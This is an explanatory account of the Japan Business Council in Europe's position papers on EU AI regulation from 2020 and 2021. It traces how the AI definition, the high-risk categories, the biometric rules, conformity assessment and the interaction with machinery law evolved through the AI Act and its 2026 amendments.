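# The Japan Business Council in Europe's responses to the EU's AI White Paper and AI Act proposal

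## JBCE and the consultations it answered

The Japan Business Council in Europe (JBCE) is a Brussels association of companies of Japanese parentage that do business in Europe. In 2020 and 2021 it wrote three papers on how the European Union should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The first answered the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a consultation document from the European Commission, which drafts EU laws. The second answered an "inception impact assessment", a 2020 notice setting out options for a law. The third answered the Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act, which the EU adopted in amended form in 2024. JBCE accepted binding rules for high-risk AI, but it wanted industry to settle the details and did not want new rules on top of the product laws its members already followed.

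### The association and its stake in AI rules

JBCE was founded in 1999 and is a non-profit under Belgian law. Its 2022 slides, *The Driver behind the EU-Japan Digital Partnership*, give its membership as 85 companies in 2018, 89 in 2020 and 92 in 2021. Members made or traded in cars, machinery, electronics, precision instruments, chemicals, medicines, glass and textiles, among other things. An older profile, AALEP's *Public Policy Advocacy of the Japan Business Council in Europe (JBCE)*, lists Canon, Casio, Daikin, Denso and Epson as members. It dates from when JBCE had about 60 members, so it shows the kind of firm that joined but is not a reliable list of the 2020 membership.

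JBCE represents companies from many industries, whereas most trade associations serve one. *Member Benefits* presents this as a selling point, and *Facilitator of Digital Cooperation* (2021) calls JBCE the only cross-sector body for Japanese companies in Europe. A carmakers' federation can simply ask the Commission to deal with cars in car law. JBCE needed a position that suited a carmaker, a camera maker and a chemicals group at once, which may be why its September 2020 reply fits on two pages and mostly states general principles.

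JBCE's Digital Innovation Committee handled AI. JBCE named Marco Canton as the committee's chair in 2020. The vice-chair, Lars Bruckner, presented the AI position to officials, and Takenobu Kurihara, a JBCE policy manager, was the contact for all three papers. AI was one of several subjects the committee covered. JBCE's posts under digital innovation include a committee discussion of privacy and cybersecurity proposals in February 2018, and comments in the spring of 2020 on the EU's data protection law and its strategy for data. The staff who handled standards and conformity were responsible for machinery law, so some of JBCE's views on AI appear in a paper about machinery.

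JBCE wrote mostly about AI built into ordinary products. Its *Reply to Inception Impact Assessment on AI* (2020) mentions driver-assistance systems, car navigation with voice recognition, industrial robots, air conditioners, and cameras that focus automatically or detect a smile. A law on AI would therefore also regulate products such as cars and cameras. In *欧州AI政策について* ("On European AI policy"), JBCE's secretary general, 長宗 (2021), told a Japanese government panel that the checks in the White Paper would also apply to companies from outside the EU. A system that failed them might need to be retrained inside the EU.

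### How EU product law works

JBCE's manufacturers already sold their goods under EU product safety law, which follows a pattern called the New Legislative Framework. The Commission later built much of its AI proposal on the same pattern. Under this framework, the law states only essential requirements, such as that a machine must not injure its operator. European standards bodies then write harmonised standards, at the Commission's request, that turn these requirements into technical specifications. Following these standards is voluntary, but a product that follows them is presumed to comply with the law.

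Before the product goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, which is a check against the requirements. Depending on the product, the maker does this alone (self-assessment) or pays an independent body to do it (third-party assessment). The maker then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and can sell it in every member state. National authorities police the market afterwards. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) on machinery gives the two aims of the existing machinery law as free movement of goods within the EU and a high level of protection for the people exposed to machinery.

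Under the Machinery Directive, the law in force in 2021, machines on the high-risk list needed third-party assessment only if the manufacturer had not built them to the harmonised standards for their type, according to Sweden's comments in the Council of the EU's *Machinery Regulation* (2022). The Commission's 2021 proposal removed this exemption. JBCE (2021) objected that compulsory third-party assessment would raise costs and delay products, and asked to keep self-assessment, which it said had worked well. JBCE's members therefore had a reason unrelated to AI to care which products a law called "high-risk".

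The Commission's case for going beyond existing law rested partly on software. In a notice quoted in *Comments on Inception Impact Assessment* (2020) by Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, the Commission argued that AI could create safety risks that product law did not clearly address, and that software sold on its own was in principle not explicitly covered at all. This argument is weaker for products that the law already covered, such as robots and cars, and JBCE's members sold many products of this kind.

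### What the Commission put out for comment

In its White Paper of 19 February 2020, the European Commission presented policy options rather than a draft law, and invited governments, industry, civil society, researchers and the general public to comment. The paper did not cover military AI. One half, the "ecosystem of excellence", dealt with money and skills and aimed to attract more than €20 billion of investment in AI a year over the following decade. The other half, the "ecosystem of trust", proposed a regulatory framework with new duties and conformity assessment for high-risk AI and a voluntary label for all other AI.

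The Commission argued that EU action was needed because people would not take up a technology they did not trust and because separate national rules would break up the single market. The second reason appealed to companies that sell the same camera in many countries, and JBCE repeated it in its reply, saying that a common approach would help the market for AI reach scale and spare firms the legal uncertainty of differing national policies. JBCE accepted a single European framework throughout, and its objections concerned how much the framework should contain.

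The inception impact assessment followed in July 2020. This is a short notice in which the Commission announces that it is considering a law and asks for comments on the options before it drafts anything. As 長宗 set them out, there were four:

- **Option 1:** no legislation. Industry would lead with soft law, meaning guidelines, standards and codes that are not legally binding.
- **Option 2:** a voluntary labelling scheme.
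- **Option 3:** mandatory requirements in law, in one of three versions. Version 3a covered only particular applications, such as biometric identification (recognising people by the face or other bodily features). Version 3b covered high-risk applications, and 3c covered all AI.
- **Option 4:** a combination of the other three, depending on the level of risk.

JBCE recommended Option 4, which could mean anything from a light mixture of Options 1 and 3a to strict rules for high-risk AI with labels for the rest. JBCE specified that legislation should cover only high-risk AI (Option 3b) and should set out only principles and a basic framework. Industry would then work out each requirement through soft law, which is close to Option 1. JBCE argued that AI changes constantly and that legislators can neither fix detailed rules in advance nor amend them quickly enough. It did not discuss the voluntary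 label of Option 2 in its reply.

On 21 April 2021 the Commission moved from policy options to legal text, proposing an AI Act that would ban some uses of AI outright and impose requirements on high-risk systems, with a conformity assessment adapted from product law. The same day, it published a revised plan for coordinating AI policy among the member states and its proposal on machinery. According to the law firm Cooley (2021), the Commission would now summarise comments and pass them to the European Parliament and the Council, which could amend the text. The deadline for comments was first set for 22 June 2021, but the period closed on 6 August, by which time 304 comments had come in, according to the legal news service JD Supra.

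### What JBCE submitted, and when

JBCE's written papers were part of a longer run of contacts with officials in Brussels and Tokyo:

- **15 June 2020.** JBCE (2020) posted its position paper on the White Paper. The accompanying notice welcomed a common European approach, pointed out that the risks of AI vary with context and purpose, and asked for more consultation with industry before any regulation took effect.
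- **10 September 2020.** JBCE replied to the inception impact assessment, on the same day as Keidanren. The notice, JBCE's *Feedback to Inception Impact Assessment on AI* (2020), puts the request in one sentence: regulate high-risk AI only, and let industry determine the detailed requirements.
- **1 October 2020.** Bruckner presented the position at an online workshop that the EU and the Japanese government chaired together. EEAS's *10th EU-Japan Digital Strategies Workshop* (2020), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, had offered industry the chance to put its views to the authorities. JBCE (2020) reported that it had asked for use of existing car and medical legislation to avoid double regulation. In the same session, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of 10th Japan-EU ICT Strategy Workshop* (2020), the EU side explained the White Paper.
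- **Autumn 2020.** JBCE ran a panel on AI governance at CEATEC, a Japanese technology fair, with speakers from the Commission, Japan's trade ministry, Fujitsu, NEC and the French group Thales. Fujitsu's Junichi Arahori argued for soft law on the ground that the current wave of AI was only ten years old.
- **Between September 2020 and early 2021.** Irina Orssich, who led the Commission's AI team, joined a knowledge-sharing session and announced a proposal for early 2021. JBCE gives no date for it. Bruckner presented the September reply, and Fujitsu and NEC staff described real uses of AI.
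- **5 March 2021.** The secretary general briefed the trade ministry's panel in Japan on the state of the debate. 長宗 ended with advice: government and industry should both lobby actively and strategically, and decide whom to approach, where and when.
- **28 April 2021.** A week after the proposal, Orssich and two colleagues took questions from the Digital Innovation Committee, as JBCE's *Debriefing on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) records. The same three returned for a session on the coordinated plan, the subject of JBCE's *2nd Debriefing on AI Act*.
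- **Late July or early August 2021.** JBCE gave its "initial feedback" on the proposed AI Act.

The last date is an inference, because the notice of the feedback is undated. That notice is number 6319 on JBCE's old website. In notice 6332, JBCE (2021) announced its machinery response of 6 August, the day the Commission stopped taking comments on the AI Act. JBCE therefore probably submitted the feedback in the last days of the consultation. The machinery paper is loosely consistent with this, since it refers readers to the September 2020 reply for JBCE's views on AI and does not mention any newer text.

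JBCE published all three papers on AI in full. This account draws on the full text of the September 2020 reply, but only on JBCE's short summaries of the June 2020 paper and the 2021 feedback. The reply cannot substitute for either, because it answered a notice about options before there was a draft law. JBCE may have asked for more, or for something different, once it had specific articles to comment on.

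JBCE's requests seem to have changed between September 2020 and its 2021 feedback. The summary of the 2021 feedback supports a horizontal framework, meaning one AI law for all sectors, and asks for a balance between regulation and innovation. It also asks for a clear definition of AI, work on standards with international organisations, and clear responsibilities for providers, which develop AI systems, and users, which operate them. In September 2020, JBCE had asked for clear criteria for identifying high-risk AI, but not for a definition of AI itself or a division of responsibilities between providers and users.

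## What counts as AI, and which AI counts as high-risk

A law on AI has to define which software it covers and which of that software is subject to heavy obligations. A broad definition does a manufacturer little harm if most of the software it covers carries no obligations.

### Which software counts as AI

Under Article 3(1) of the April 2021 proposal, software had to meet two conditions to be an AI system. Its developers had used at least one technique from a list in Annex I, and it could generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans had set. Annex I contained three groups of techniques:

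- machine learning, including deep learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules and stored facts;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (revising a probability as new data arrive), and search and optimisation methods.

The proposal would have let the Commission amend this list as technology and markets changed, according to recital 6, which EU Monitor reproduces.

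The last group covered a lot of software that few engineers would call AI, such as automatic focus, which JBCE counted among its harmless products. Many cameras focus by moving the lens in small steps, measuring the image's contrast and stopping where it is highest. This is a search method, and the software's output determines where the lens goes, so autofocus was an AI system on a literal reading. A controller that estimates a robot arm's position from noisy sensor readings would also have qualified, because it uses Bayesian estimation. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), the trade association for digital technology companies, objected to the same group of techniques.

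Being classed as AI would have had little effect on most of this software, because the proposal attached mandatory requirements to high-risk systems and transparency duties to a few other types, and left the rest to voluntary codes. Products with safety functions could be affected more. If a press used conventional statistical software to determine when to stop, the definition made that software AI, and its safety function could then make it high-risk AI, even though the machine had not changed. The broad definition therefore probably mattered more to machine builders than to sellers of office software.

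In the published summary of its 2021 feedback, JBCE calls for a "clear definition of AI" but proposes no wording and does not name any technique to remove from Annex I. A clear definition need not be narrow. Annex I was broad but fairly easy to apply, since a developer knows whether a program uses Bayesian estimation. JBCE probably also wanted a narrower definition, given what its members make, but the summary does not establish that.

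In December 2022 the Council narrowed the definition of AI to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). The digital rights group Access Now had opposed such a change during the Council's discussions, warning that it would turn the law into a "paper tiger".

Article 3(1) of the AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system, without listing techniques, as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. Inference is the key requirement, and Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The law therefore probably doesn't cover a hand-written focusing routine, but it does cover one trained on photographs of faces.

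This definition is narrower than the 2021 text but harder to check. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, added a list of AI types for the bodies that certify high-risk systems. One entry still covers "AI systems based on search and optimisation". The entry applies only to products that meet the definition, but a manufacturer cannot assume that its software is exempt just because it uses an old method.

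### Where the high-risk line runs

In the White Paper, the Commission proposed that an AI application should count as high-risk if it met two conditions. It had to be in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and the particular use also had to be risky. A hospital's appointment system would not normally count as high-risk, because healthcare is a risky sector but booking appointments is not a risky use. The Commission also proposed treating some uses as high-risk in any sector, such as recruitment, uses affecting workers' rights, and remote biometric identification.

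JBCE welcomed the test as a preliminary idea but considered it unfinished. It wanted clear criteria and definitions, worked out in dialogue with industry, so that companies could tell high-risk from low-risk AI with legal certainty. The distinction mattered to JBCE because its preferred policy, Option 4 as JBCE interpreted it, would impose new mandatory rules only on high-risk AI.

Other respondents to the public consultation also had trouble with the Commission's definition of high-risk AI. According to 長宗, 61% did not answer when asked whether they agreed with it. Businesses tended to find the category vague or too broad, and civil society groups found it too narrow.

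The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, workers and other interest groups, warned in July 2020 that the test could leave dangerous loopholes. Its rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, gave the example of political advertising on Facebook, which she said would not count as high-risk, whatever its effects, because advertising is a low-risk sector. Exempting whole sectors suited many JBCE members, since a list that left out consumer electronics and factory equipment would exempt those products without individual review.

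The Commission dropped the sector test in its 2021 proposal and replaced it with two routes into the high-risk category. Under Article 6(1), which European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) calls the product safety route, an AI system was high-risk if it was a product covered by listed EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needed third-party conformity assessment. Under Article 6(2), a system was high-risk if its use was listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas, including biometric identification, employment, education and law enforcement.

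The current law keeps both routes, with changes that bring it closer to what JBCE wanted. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but never if it profiles people. For products, the 2026 amendments define a safety function as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance, performance, convenience or quality control, but Article 6(1b) still includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

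The European Union said it changed the definition because the earlier one was too unclear for providers and could extend the high-risk class beyond what the risks justified. JBCE had asked for legal certainty on this boundary six years earlier, in 2020. The requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

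### Four products that JBCE called not high-risk

JBCE's September 2020 reply gives examples of AI that JBCE considered not high-risk, grouped under mobility, manufacturing, and "home, offices & shops". It gives no reason for classifying any of them this way. The table applies the White Paper's test, the 2021 proposal and the current law to four of the examples. The White Paper column is the least certain, because the Commission never finished the list of sectors.

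| System | White Paper (2020) | Proposal (2021) | AI Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance and monitoring | Probably high-risk | High-risk if a safety component, but left to vehicle law | The same |
| Industrial robots | Probably not high-risk | High-risk if AI performs a safety function | High-risk if AI is a safety component, but left to machinery law |
| Smile detection in cameras | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
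| "Emotion visualization" | Depends on the place of use | Usually a duty to inform people; high-risk for monitoring staff | High-risk; banned in workplaces and schools, with exceptions |

JBCE's claim about driver assistance is hard to defend. The Commission named transport as one of its sectors, and a failure in a system that brakes the car or wakes a drowsy driver can kill people. A safety benefit does not take a system out of the high-risk category, though JBCE could have replied that such systems reduce accidents and leave the driver in charge. Under both the proposal and the current law, AI that performs a safety function in a car is a safety component, and the car needs type approval from a public authority before sale.

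However, the classification has little direct effect. Article 2(2) of the AI Act leaves cars almost entirely to vehicle law, and Articles 107 and 109 require the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. JBCE was wrong about the classification, but it largely got the treatment it had asked for at the October 2020 workshop. The rules on emotion recognition also do not cover monitoring a driver for tiredness, because recital 18 treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion.

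Whether the AI in an industrial robot is high-risk depends on what it does. JBCE referred to the "intellectualization of industrial robots", which could mean software that recognises parts on a conveyor or software that stops the arm when a worker comes near. Manufacturing was not among the sectors that the Commission named in 2020, so either kind would probably not have been high-risk under the White Paper's test. In 2021, the Commission's machinery proposal, which accompanied the AI Act proposal, required third-party assessment for AI that performs safety functions. This met the second condition of Article 6(1) of the AI Act proposal, making the software that stops the arm high-risk, but usually not the software that recognises parts.

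The 2026 amendments keep that distinction, although some robots remain difficult to classify. Software that plans a faster path for a robot's arm is performance optimisation, which Article 6(1a) excludes. But if an error could swing the arm into a worker, Article 6(1b) makes the software a safety component. A manufacturer would presumably consider whether a fence or an independent stop mechanism prevents the injury, but the article does not specify this.

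The amendments also moved machinery into the same group as cars, so that most of the AI Act no longer applies to robots directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law by August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a manufacturer will not need separate assessments for the AI component and the whole machine. This removes the kind of duplication JBCE complained about in 2020, but JBCE's *Proposal for a Regulation on Machinery Products* (2021) had argued that product safety laws should not contain AI requirements.

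Smile detection is easy to classify as not high-risk. A camera that takes a picture when someone smiles performs no safety function and is not listed in Annex III. Many cameras have Wi-Fi and so fall under the EU's radio equipment law, which sometimes requires third-party assessment. But since 2026, Article 6(1c) has made clear that an assessment required only for radio interference or similar risks does not count towards high-risk status.

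In 2021, it was unclear whether detecting a smile would count as emotion recognition, which professional users would have had to disclose to the people exposed to it. Under Recital 18 of the final law, detecting an obvious expression such as a smile is not emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer what the person feels.

"Emotion visualization" falls on the other side of that distinction. JBCE does not describe the product, but the name suggests a system that infers and displays people's feelings. Under the White Paper, such a system would probably not have been high-risk in a shop, but might have come under the exception for workers' rights if it tracked office staff. The 2021 proposal required users to tell people when they were exposed to emotion recognition, and classed the technology as high-risk in policing and migration control. A separate entry on employment covered systems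 for monitoring and evaluating workers.

The proposal's definition of emotion recognition also arguably left out a shop camera that inferred emotions from faces but could not identify anyone. The definition depended on the use of biometric data, which the proposal defined as data that can identify a particular person. The final law removed the identification condition from the definition of biometric data and listed emotion recognition in Annex III as a separate high-risk use.

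Article 5(1)(f) goes further and bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, so a shop that uses AI to infer its cashiers' moods is already breaking the law unless an exception applies. A system that infers customers' moods will instead be classed as high-risk.

The EESC had said in July 2020, two months before JBCE's reply, that tracking emotions had no place in the European approach to AI. The example is also hard to reconcile with JBCE's point in June 2020 that risk varies with context. On that view, "emotion visualization" cannot be low-risk as a product type, because the same software could entertain a family at home or help a manager decide whom to dismiss.

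### Facial recognition

JBCE argued from context more consistently on facial recognition. It pointed out that many different technologies process biometric data, and warned against a single rule for all of them. It believed a general ban would harm innovation and competitiveness. It wanted the framework to leave out biometric applications that are not high-risk, and its product list included biometric systems for unlocking and starting a car. JBCE accepted that some remote identification systems in public spaces could be high-risk and should be regulated, but said they should be allowed if they met the requirements.

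A leaked draft of the White Paper had included a ban on remote biometric identification, as 長宗 told the Japanese panel in March 2021. Biometric Update's *New EU AI strategy puts remote biometric identification in high risk category* reports that the Commission removed the ban from the published version, treated the technology as high-risk and opened a debate on when its use could be justified. In the consultation that followed, 28% of respondents wanted a ban on biometric identification in public places and 6% were content with the existing rules. Among businesses, 30% would allow it under certain conditions, which was also JBCE's position.

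The main objection to that position concerns fundamental rights. Xabier Lareo, who presented the view of the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, argued that mass surveillance in public harms privacy and can discourage people from assembling and speaking freely. Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed* reports that Lareo did not oppose all biometrics. Complying with product requirements can make a system more accurate and easier to audit, but it does not answer this objection, because people who avoid a demonstration for fear of being recognised have at least as much reason to stay away when the cameras work well.

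The digital rights network EDRi argued in *Strictly regulate high risk uses of biometrics* that a system is not automatically lawful just because the AI Act does not prohibit it, since data protection law still applies. JBCE's wording did not distinguish between meeting a product standard and having a legal right to identify people.

The final law regulates remote identification according to who uses it and for what. Article 5(1)(h) bans the police from using it in real time in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must normally authorise it beforehand. The Commission had proposed a similar ban with exceptions in 2021. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to remove the exceptions, but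 the final compromise restored them.

The AI Act classifies other remote identification as high-risk but does not ban it, which is close to what JBCE requested. Annex III also excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, so unlocking a car with the owner's face is not high-risk on that ground. Private companies that want to identify people in public still need a basis in data protection law, often explicit consent. In the March 2021 slides, 長宗 noted that facial recognition in public places could serve many public interests but that it is hard to get consent from the people it captures.

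## The duties on high-risk AI and how compliance is checked

JBCE wrote little in September 2020 about the individual duties that should apply to high-risk AI. Its secretary general said more about them in the March 2021 talk in Japan. The slides by 長宗 list six kinds of requirement from the White Paper, with concerns for companies next to some of them. The Commission's proposal covered all six a month later.

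### Six requirements and the concerns about them

| Subject | White Paper (2020) | Proposal (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reliable data | Relevant, representative, error-free and complete data (Article 10) |
| Records | Records of programming and training, and in some cases the data sets | Technical documentation and automatic logs (Articles 11 and 12) |
| Information | Telling people, for example, that they are dealing with AI | Instructions for the user, covering accuracy and known risks (Article 13) |
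| Robustness and accuracy | Resistance to attack, reproducible results | The same aims, plus cybersecurity (Article 15) |
| Human oversight | Review before a decision takes effect, later correction, or a stop button | A design that lets a person understand, override and stop the system (Article 14) |
| Remote biometric identification | A debate on when to allow it | Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it (Article 14) |

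The proposal added a duty to manage risk. Under Article 9, the provider had to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, test the result and repeat these steps throughout the system's life.

JBCE called it unrealistic to store every data set and pointed out that one AI system may train another. The record-keeping duty also had to fit with EU data protection law, under which companies must delete personal data they no longer need. The White Paper had suggested keeping the data sets themselves only in certain justified cases. The proposal mostly required a description of where the data came from and how the developer had selected, labelled and cleaned it. However, Article 64 gave authorities full access to the training data, which a company could not provide if it had, for example, deleted photographs of faces for privacy reasons.

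長宗 also warned that hasty and excessive demands for human involvement might hold back innovation. This is a fair point about some products, since nobody can approve each decision of a system that must act within a fraction of a second. But review before every decision was only one form of oversight in the White Paper, and the AI Act proposal let providers choose measures that suited the system.

The slides mention retraining inside the EU only in the summary of the White Paper, not among the concerns, but Japanese companies had reason to notice it. A firm that had trained a model in Japan would need engineers, computers and perhaps its training data in Europe to repeat the work. It might also have to expose confidential methods and maintain separate versions for the EU and other markets. Privacy law did not require any of this, because the EU had recognised Japan's data protection as adequate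 in 2019, so companies could send personal data from Europe to Japan.

The Commission had given retraining in the EU as one example of a remedy, but its AI Act proposal did not require it. Article 10(4) instead required training data to take account of the place and setting where people would use the system. A maker of hospital scanners that had trained its software only on images of Japanese patients might therefore need European images, but it could retrain the software in Japan.

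### Principles in law, details from industry

JBCE would have the law set principles and industry set the details. For example, the law might require a system to be accurate enough for its purpose and leave companies to agree on how to measure errors and how many to accept.

The AI Act's history partly supports JBCE's argument that AI changes too quickly for detailed legislation. The law took just over three years from proposal to adoption. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's proposal had not covered. A detailed test written into the 2021 proposal would probably have become outdated.

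One objection is that companies would be writing their own duties. They have an interest in choosing a test their products already pass, while people harmed by errors, such as a job applicant the software wrongly rejects, would have no say. JBCE did not address this in its reply. It named no public body to approve the details and proposed no fallback if industry failed to agree.

The proposal relied on harmonised standards, which are close to JBCE's model but give public authorities more control. Industry experts draft much of each standard, but the Commission assesses it before it has legal effect. Article 41 also let the Commission write "common specifications" itself where standards were missing or inadequate.

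In its August 2021 paper, JBCE opposed the equivalent power in the machinery proposal, asking the Commission not to adopt technical specifications as an alternative to harmonised standards. It also asked the Commission to align its standards with those of the international bodies ISO and IEC. JBCE wanted a level playing field for companies that sell in several markets. In its 2021 feedback on the AI Act, it likewise asked for work on standards with international organisations. A manufacturer that can design and test a product to one standard doesn't have to repeat the work for Europe. But an international standard helps with EU law only as far as it covers the EU's requirements. These include protection of fundamental rights, which engineering standards don't usually cover.

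The standards came late, which was one of the reasons the European Union gave for postponing the high-risk requirements in 2026. JBCE had argued that legislators were too slow to handle the details, but the standards bodies were slow too. Looser industry guidelines might have appeared sooner, although following them would not have given a company a presumption of compliance. The delay also shows a drawback of JBCE's objection to the Commission's fallback specifications. Without either these or the standards, a company knows the principle but not how to show that it complies.

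### When a customer retrains the system

The proposal placed most duties on the provider, who had to design the system to meet the requirements, document it and have it assessed. The user had to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. This division suits a product that does not change after it is sold. In 2021 JBCE asked for clear responsibilities between the two, which matter, for example, when customers can retrain the software.

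Suppose an electronics company sells software for sorting letters by subject. A customer retrains it on old job applications and uses it to rank candidates, which is a high-risk use. Somebody now has to document the training data and test for bias, but the supplier has never seen the applications and the customer doesn't know how the original model was built.

Under Article 28 of the proposal, a customer became the provider of a high-risk system if it changed the system's purpose or substantially modified it. But the letter-sorting software was not high-risk when the customer bought it, so the rule did not clearly apply. The *Joint Letter on AI Proposal* (2021) described a similar problem when police use an openly available tool for detecting deepfakes. It objected that the main burden fell on providers, who often had neither the knowledge nor the means to comply.

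Article 25 of the final law closes this gap. A customer that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its provider in place of the original supplier. The supplier must still cooperate, and the 2026 amendments specify that this includes handing over sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. Authorities can now fine companies that breach these duties.

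However, a supplier owes the customer no cooperation if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. I expect many suppliers to do this. The responsibilities are then clear, as JBCE wanted, but the customer has to meet them without the documents it needs. For robots, machinery law applies instead, and whoever substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties.

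### Checks before and after sale

Under Article 43 of the proposal, the type of system determined who checked it:

- **Most uses in Annex III, such as recruitment:** the provider assessed itself. It checked its quality management system, compared the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirmed that its development process and monitoring plans matched the documentation.
- **Biometric identification:** the provider could assess itself only if it had fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it needed an independent body.
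- **AI in regulated products:** the provider followed the procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added to it.

For most Annex III systems the provider also had to make an entry in a public EU database.

JBCE had said in September 2020 that new checks before sale, such as testing, inspection, certification and verification of algorithms or data sets, could be disproportionate for certain applications, which it did not name. The proposal partly met this concern because it required few additional systems to be assessed by an independent body. Self-assessment still costs money, though, and relies on providers to judge their own work honestly.

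JBCE was more open to a mechanism for checking that AI remains trustworthy throughout its lifetime. It did not say whether this should replace checks before sale or add to them. Such ongoing checks make technical sense because a system that keeps learning may behave differently a year after its assessment. The proposal required both kinds of check. Providers had to collect data on performance after sale and report serious incidents, and a substantial modification required a new assessment. Changes to a learning system did not require one if the provider had planned them and described them in the original assessment.

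長宗 also raised a concern about trade secrets, noting that algorithms, training methods and training processes are confidential and asking for clear rules on how EU authorities would examine them. The proposal allowed authorities to see source code on a reasoned request if they needed it to assess compliance, and required them to protect confidential information. The final law is stricter, requiring market surveillance authorities to exhaust testing and audits, or find them insufficient, before seeing source code.

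JBCE also doubted that a new independent AI authority would add much, because some potentially high-risk sectors already had strict pre-sale rules. According to JBCE's summary of party positions in 長宗's slides, the centre-left group in the European Parliament wanted a new EU-level supervisor, while the centrist and centre-right groups opposed one. The Commission proposed national supervision coordinated by an EU board, and left AI in regulated products to the authorities that already oversaw those products.

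The EU later set up an AI Office inside the Commission. The 2026 amendments give it exclusive powers, with some exceptions, over AI systems that a company builds on a general-purpose model from its own corporate group. The Office also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A JBCE member that sells cameras or robots will normally still deal with national authorities, but one that builds services on its own large model may deal with the AI Office instead.

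### Machinery and double regulation

Double regulation means two laws impose overlapping duties on the same product. For example, in April 2021 the Commission published two proposals that would both have applied to a robot that uses AI to stop its arm when a worker approaches. The AI Act proposal would have required risk management, documentation, logs and human oversight for the AI. The machinery proposal set safety requirements for the whole robot, including some for machines that learn or work alongside people.

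The Commission intended manufacturers to go through one assessment, under machinery law. This avoids a second inspection, but manufacturers must still meet two sets of requirements, which different standards committees and authorities might interpret differently. A manufacturer could meet one set and still have to produce new records for the other.

JBCE responded in August 2021 that machinery law was not the right instrument for AI, human-robot collaboration or connected devices. It wanted product safety laws to stay technology-neutral, stating what a machine must achieve without singling out particular techniques. It argued that adding AI or cybersecurity requirements to each product law separately created a high risk of conflicting rules. For cybersecurity, it preferred a horizontal framework with voluntary certification. It also wanted software updates treated separately, arguing that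 software is not always part of a machine's compliance.

This was a change from the October 2020 workshop, where JBCE had wanted to rely on existing product laws. In its September 2020 reply, it had said that legislators should amend those laws if necessary. Legislators can prevent overlap by putting the AI duties into each product law or by putting them all into one AI law, but they cannot do both for the same product. This tension was already present in the September reply, where JBCE also preferred a future-proof framework to "specific and sectorial regulations".

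One possible explanation is that JBCE consistently opposed whichever rules would have been added on top of others, although it never described its position that way. In 2020 no AI law existed, and relying on product law was a way to limit new rules. By August 2021 a general AI law had been proposed, and AI clauses in machinery law looked like a second layer.

JBCE got part of what it wanted on self-assessment of machines. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, divides its list of higher-risk machines in two. According to *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, third-party assessment is always compulsory for Part A, while makers of Part B machines can assess themselves if they follow a suitable harmonised standard. But Part A includes safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine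 learning, so the robots most relevant to JBCE's views on AI are the least likely to qualify for self-assessment.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The AI Act adopted in 2024 listed machinery and medical devices in Section A of Annex I, so its requirements applied to them directly, alongside product law. The 2026 amendments moved machinery to Section B, which includes cars. This change came during the negotiations. The Commission had not proposed it, according to a British government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's assessment.

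The European Union has told the Commission to add AI requirements to machinery law by August 2028. These must include quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply.

Industry groups disagreed about how much this would help. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) called the agreement a major win that would end double conformity assessment and save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. I would treat that figure as an upper limit, because DIGITALEUROPE is an interested party and Article 43 had already placed the AI check inside the machinery procedure. VDMA, Germany's association of machinery makers, had supported the move in principle but warned during the negotiations that complicated new provisions were undoing the benefit.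 It preferred the original rules to a halfway solution.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards, and that workers can die when it fails. The amendments require a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but that protection depends on rules the Commission has yet to write. If the Commission misses the 2028 deadline, the AI Act's own requirements will not apply in place of the missing rules. This may affect few machines at first, since the British government expects relatively few to meet the high-risk test at present.

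The result is mixed for JBCE. Machinery makers get a single main set of rules, but a company that makes robots, cars and medical scanners will have its AI duties set out in three different places. JBCE warned about this kind of fragmentation in 2021.

Medical devices stayed in Section A, which DIGITALEUROPE criticised, but the amendments give their makers some relief. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit the AI Act's duties because product law already gives equal or better protection. Makers can also include the AI Act's quality management in the system they already run for product law. Where product law lets a maker that follows harmonised standards assess itself, it can still do so when high-risk AI is involved, as long as it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

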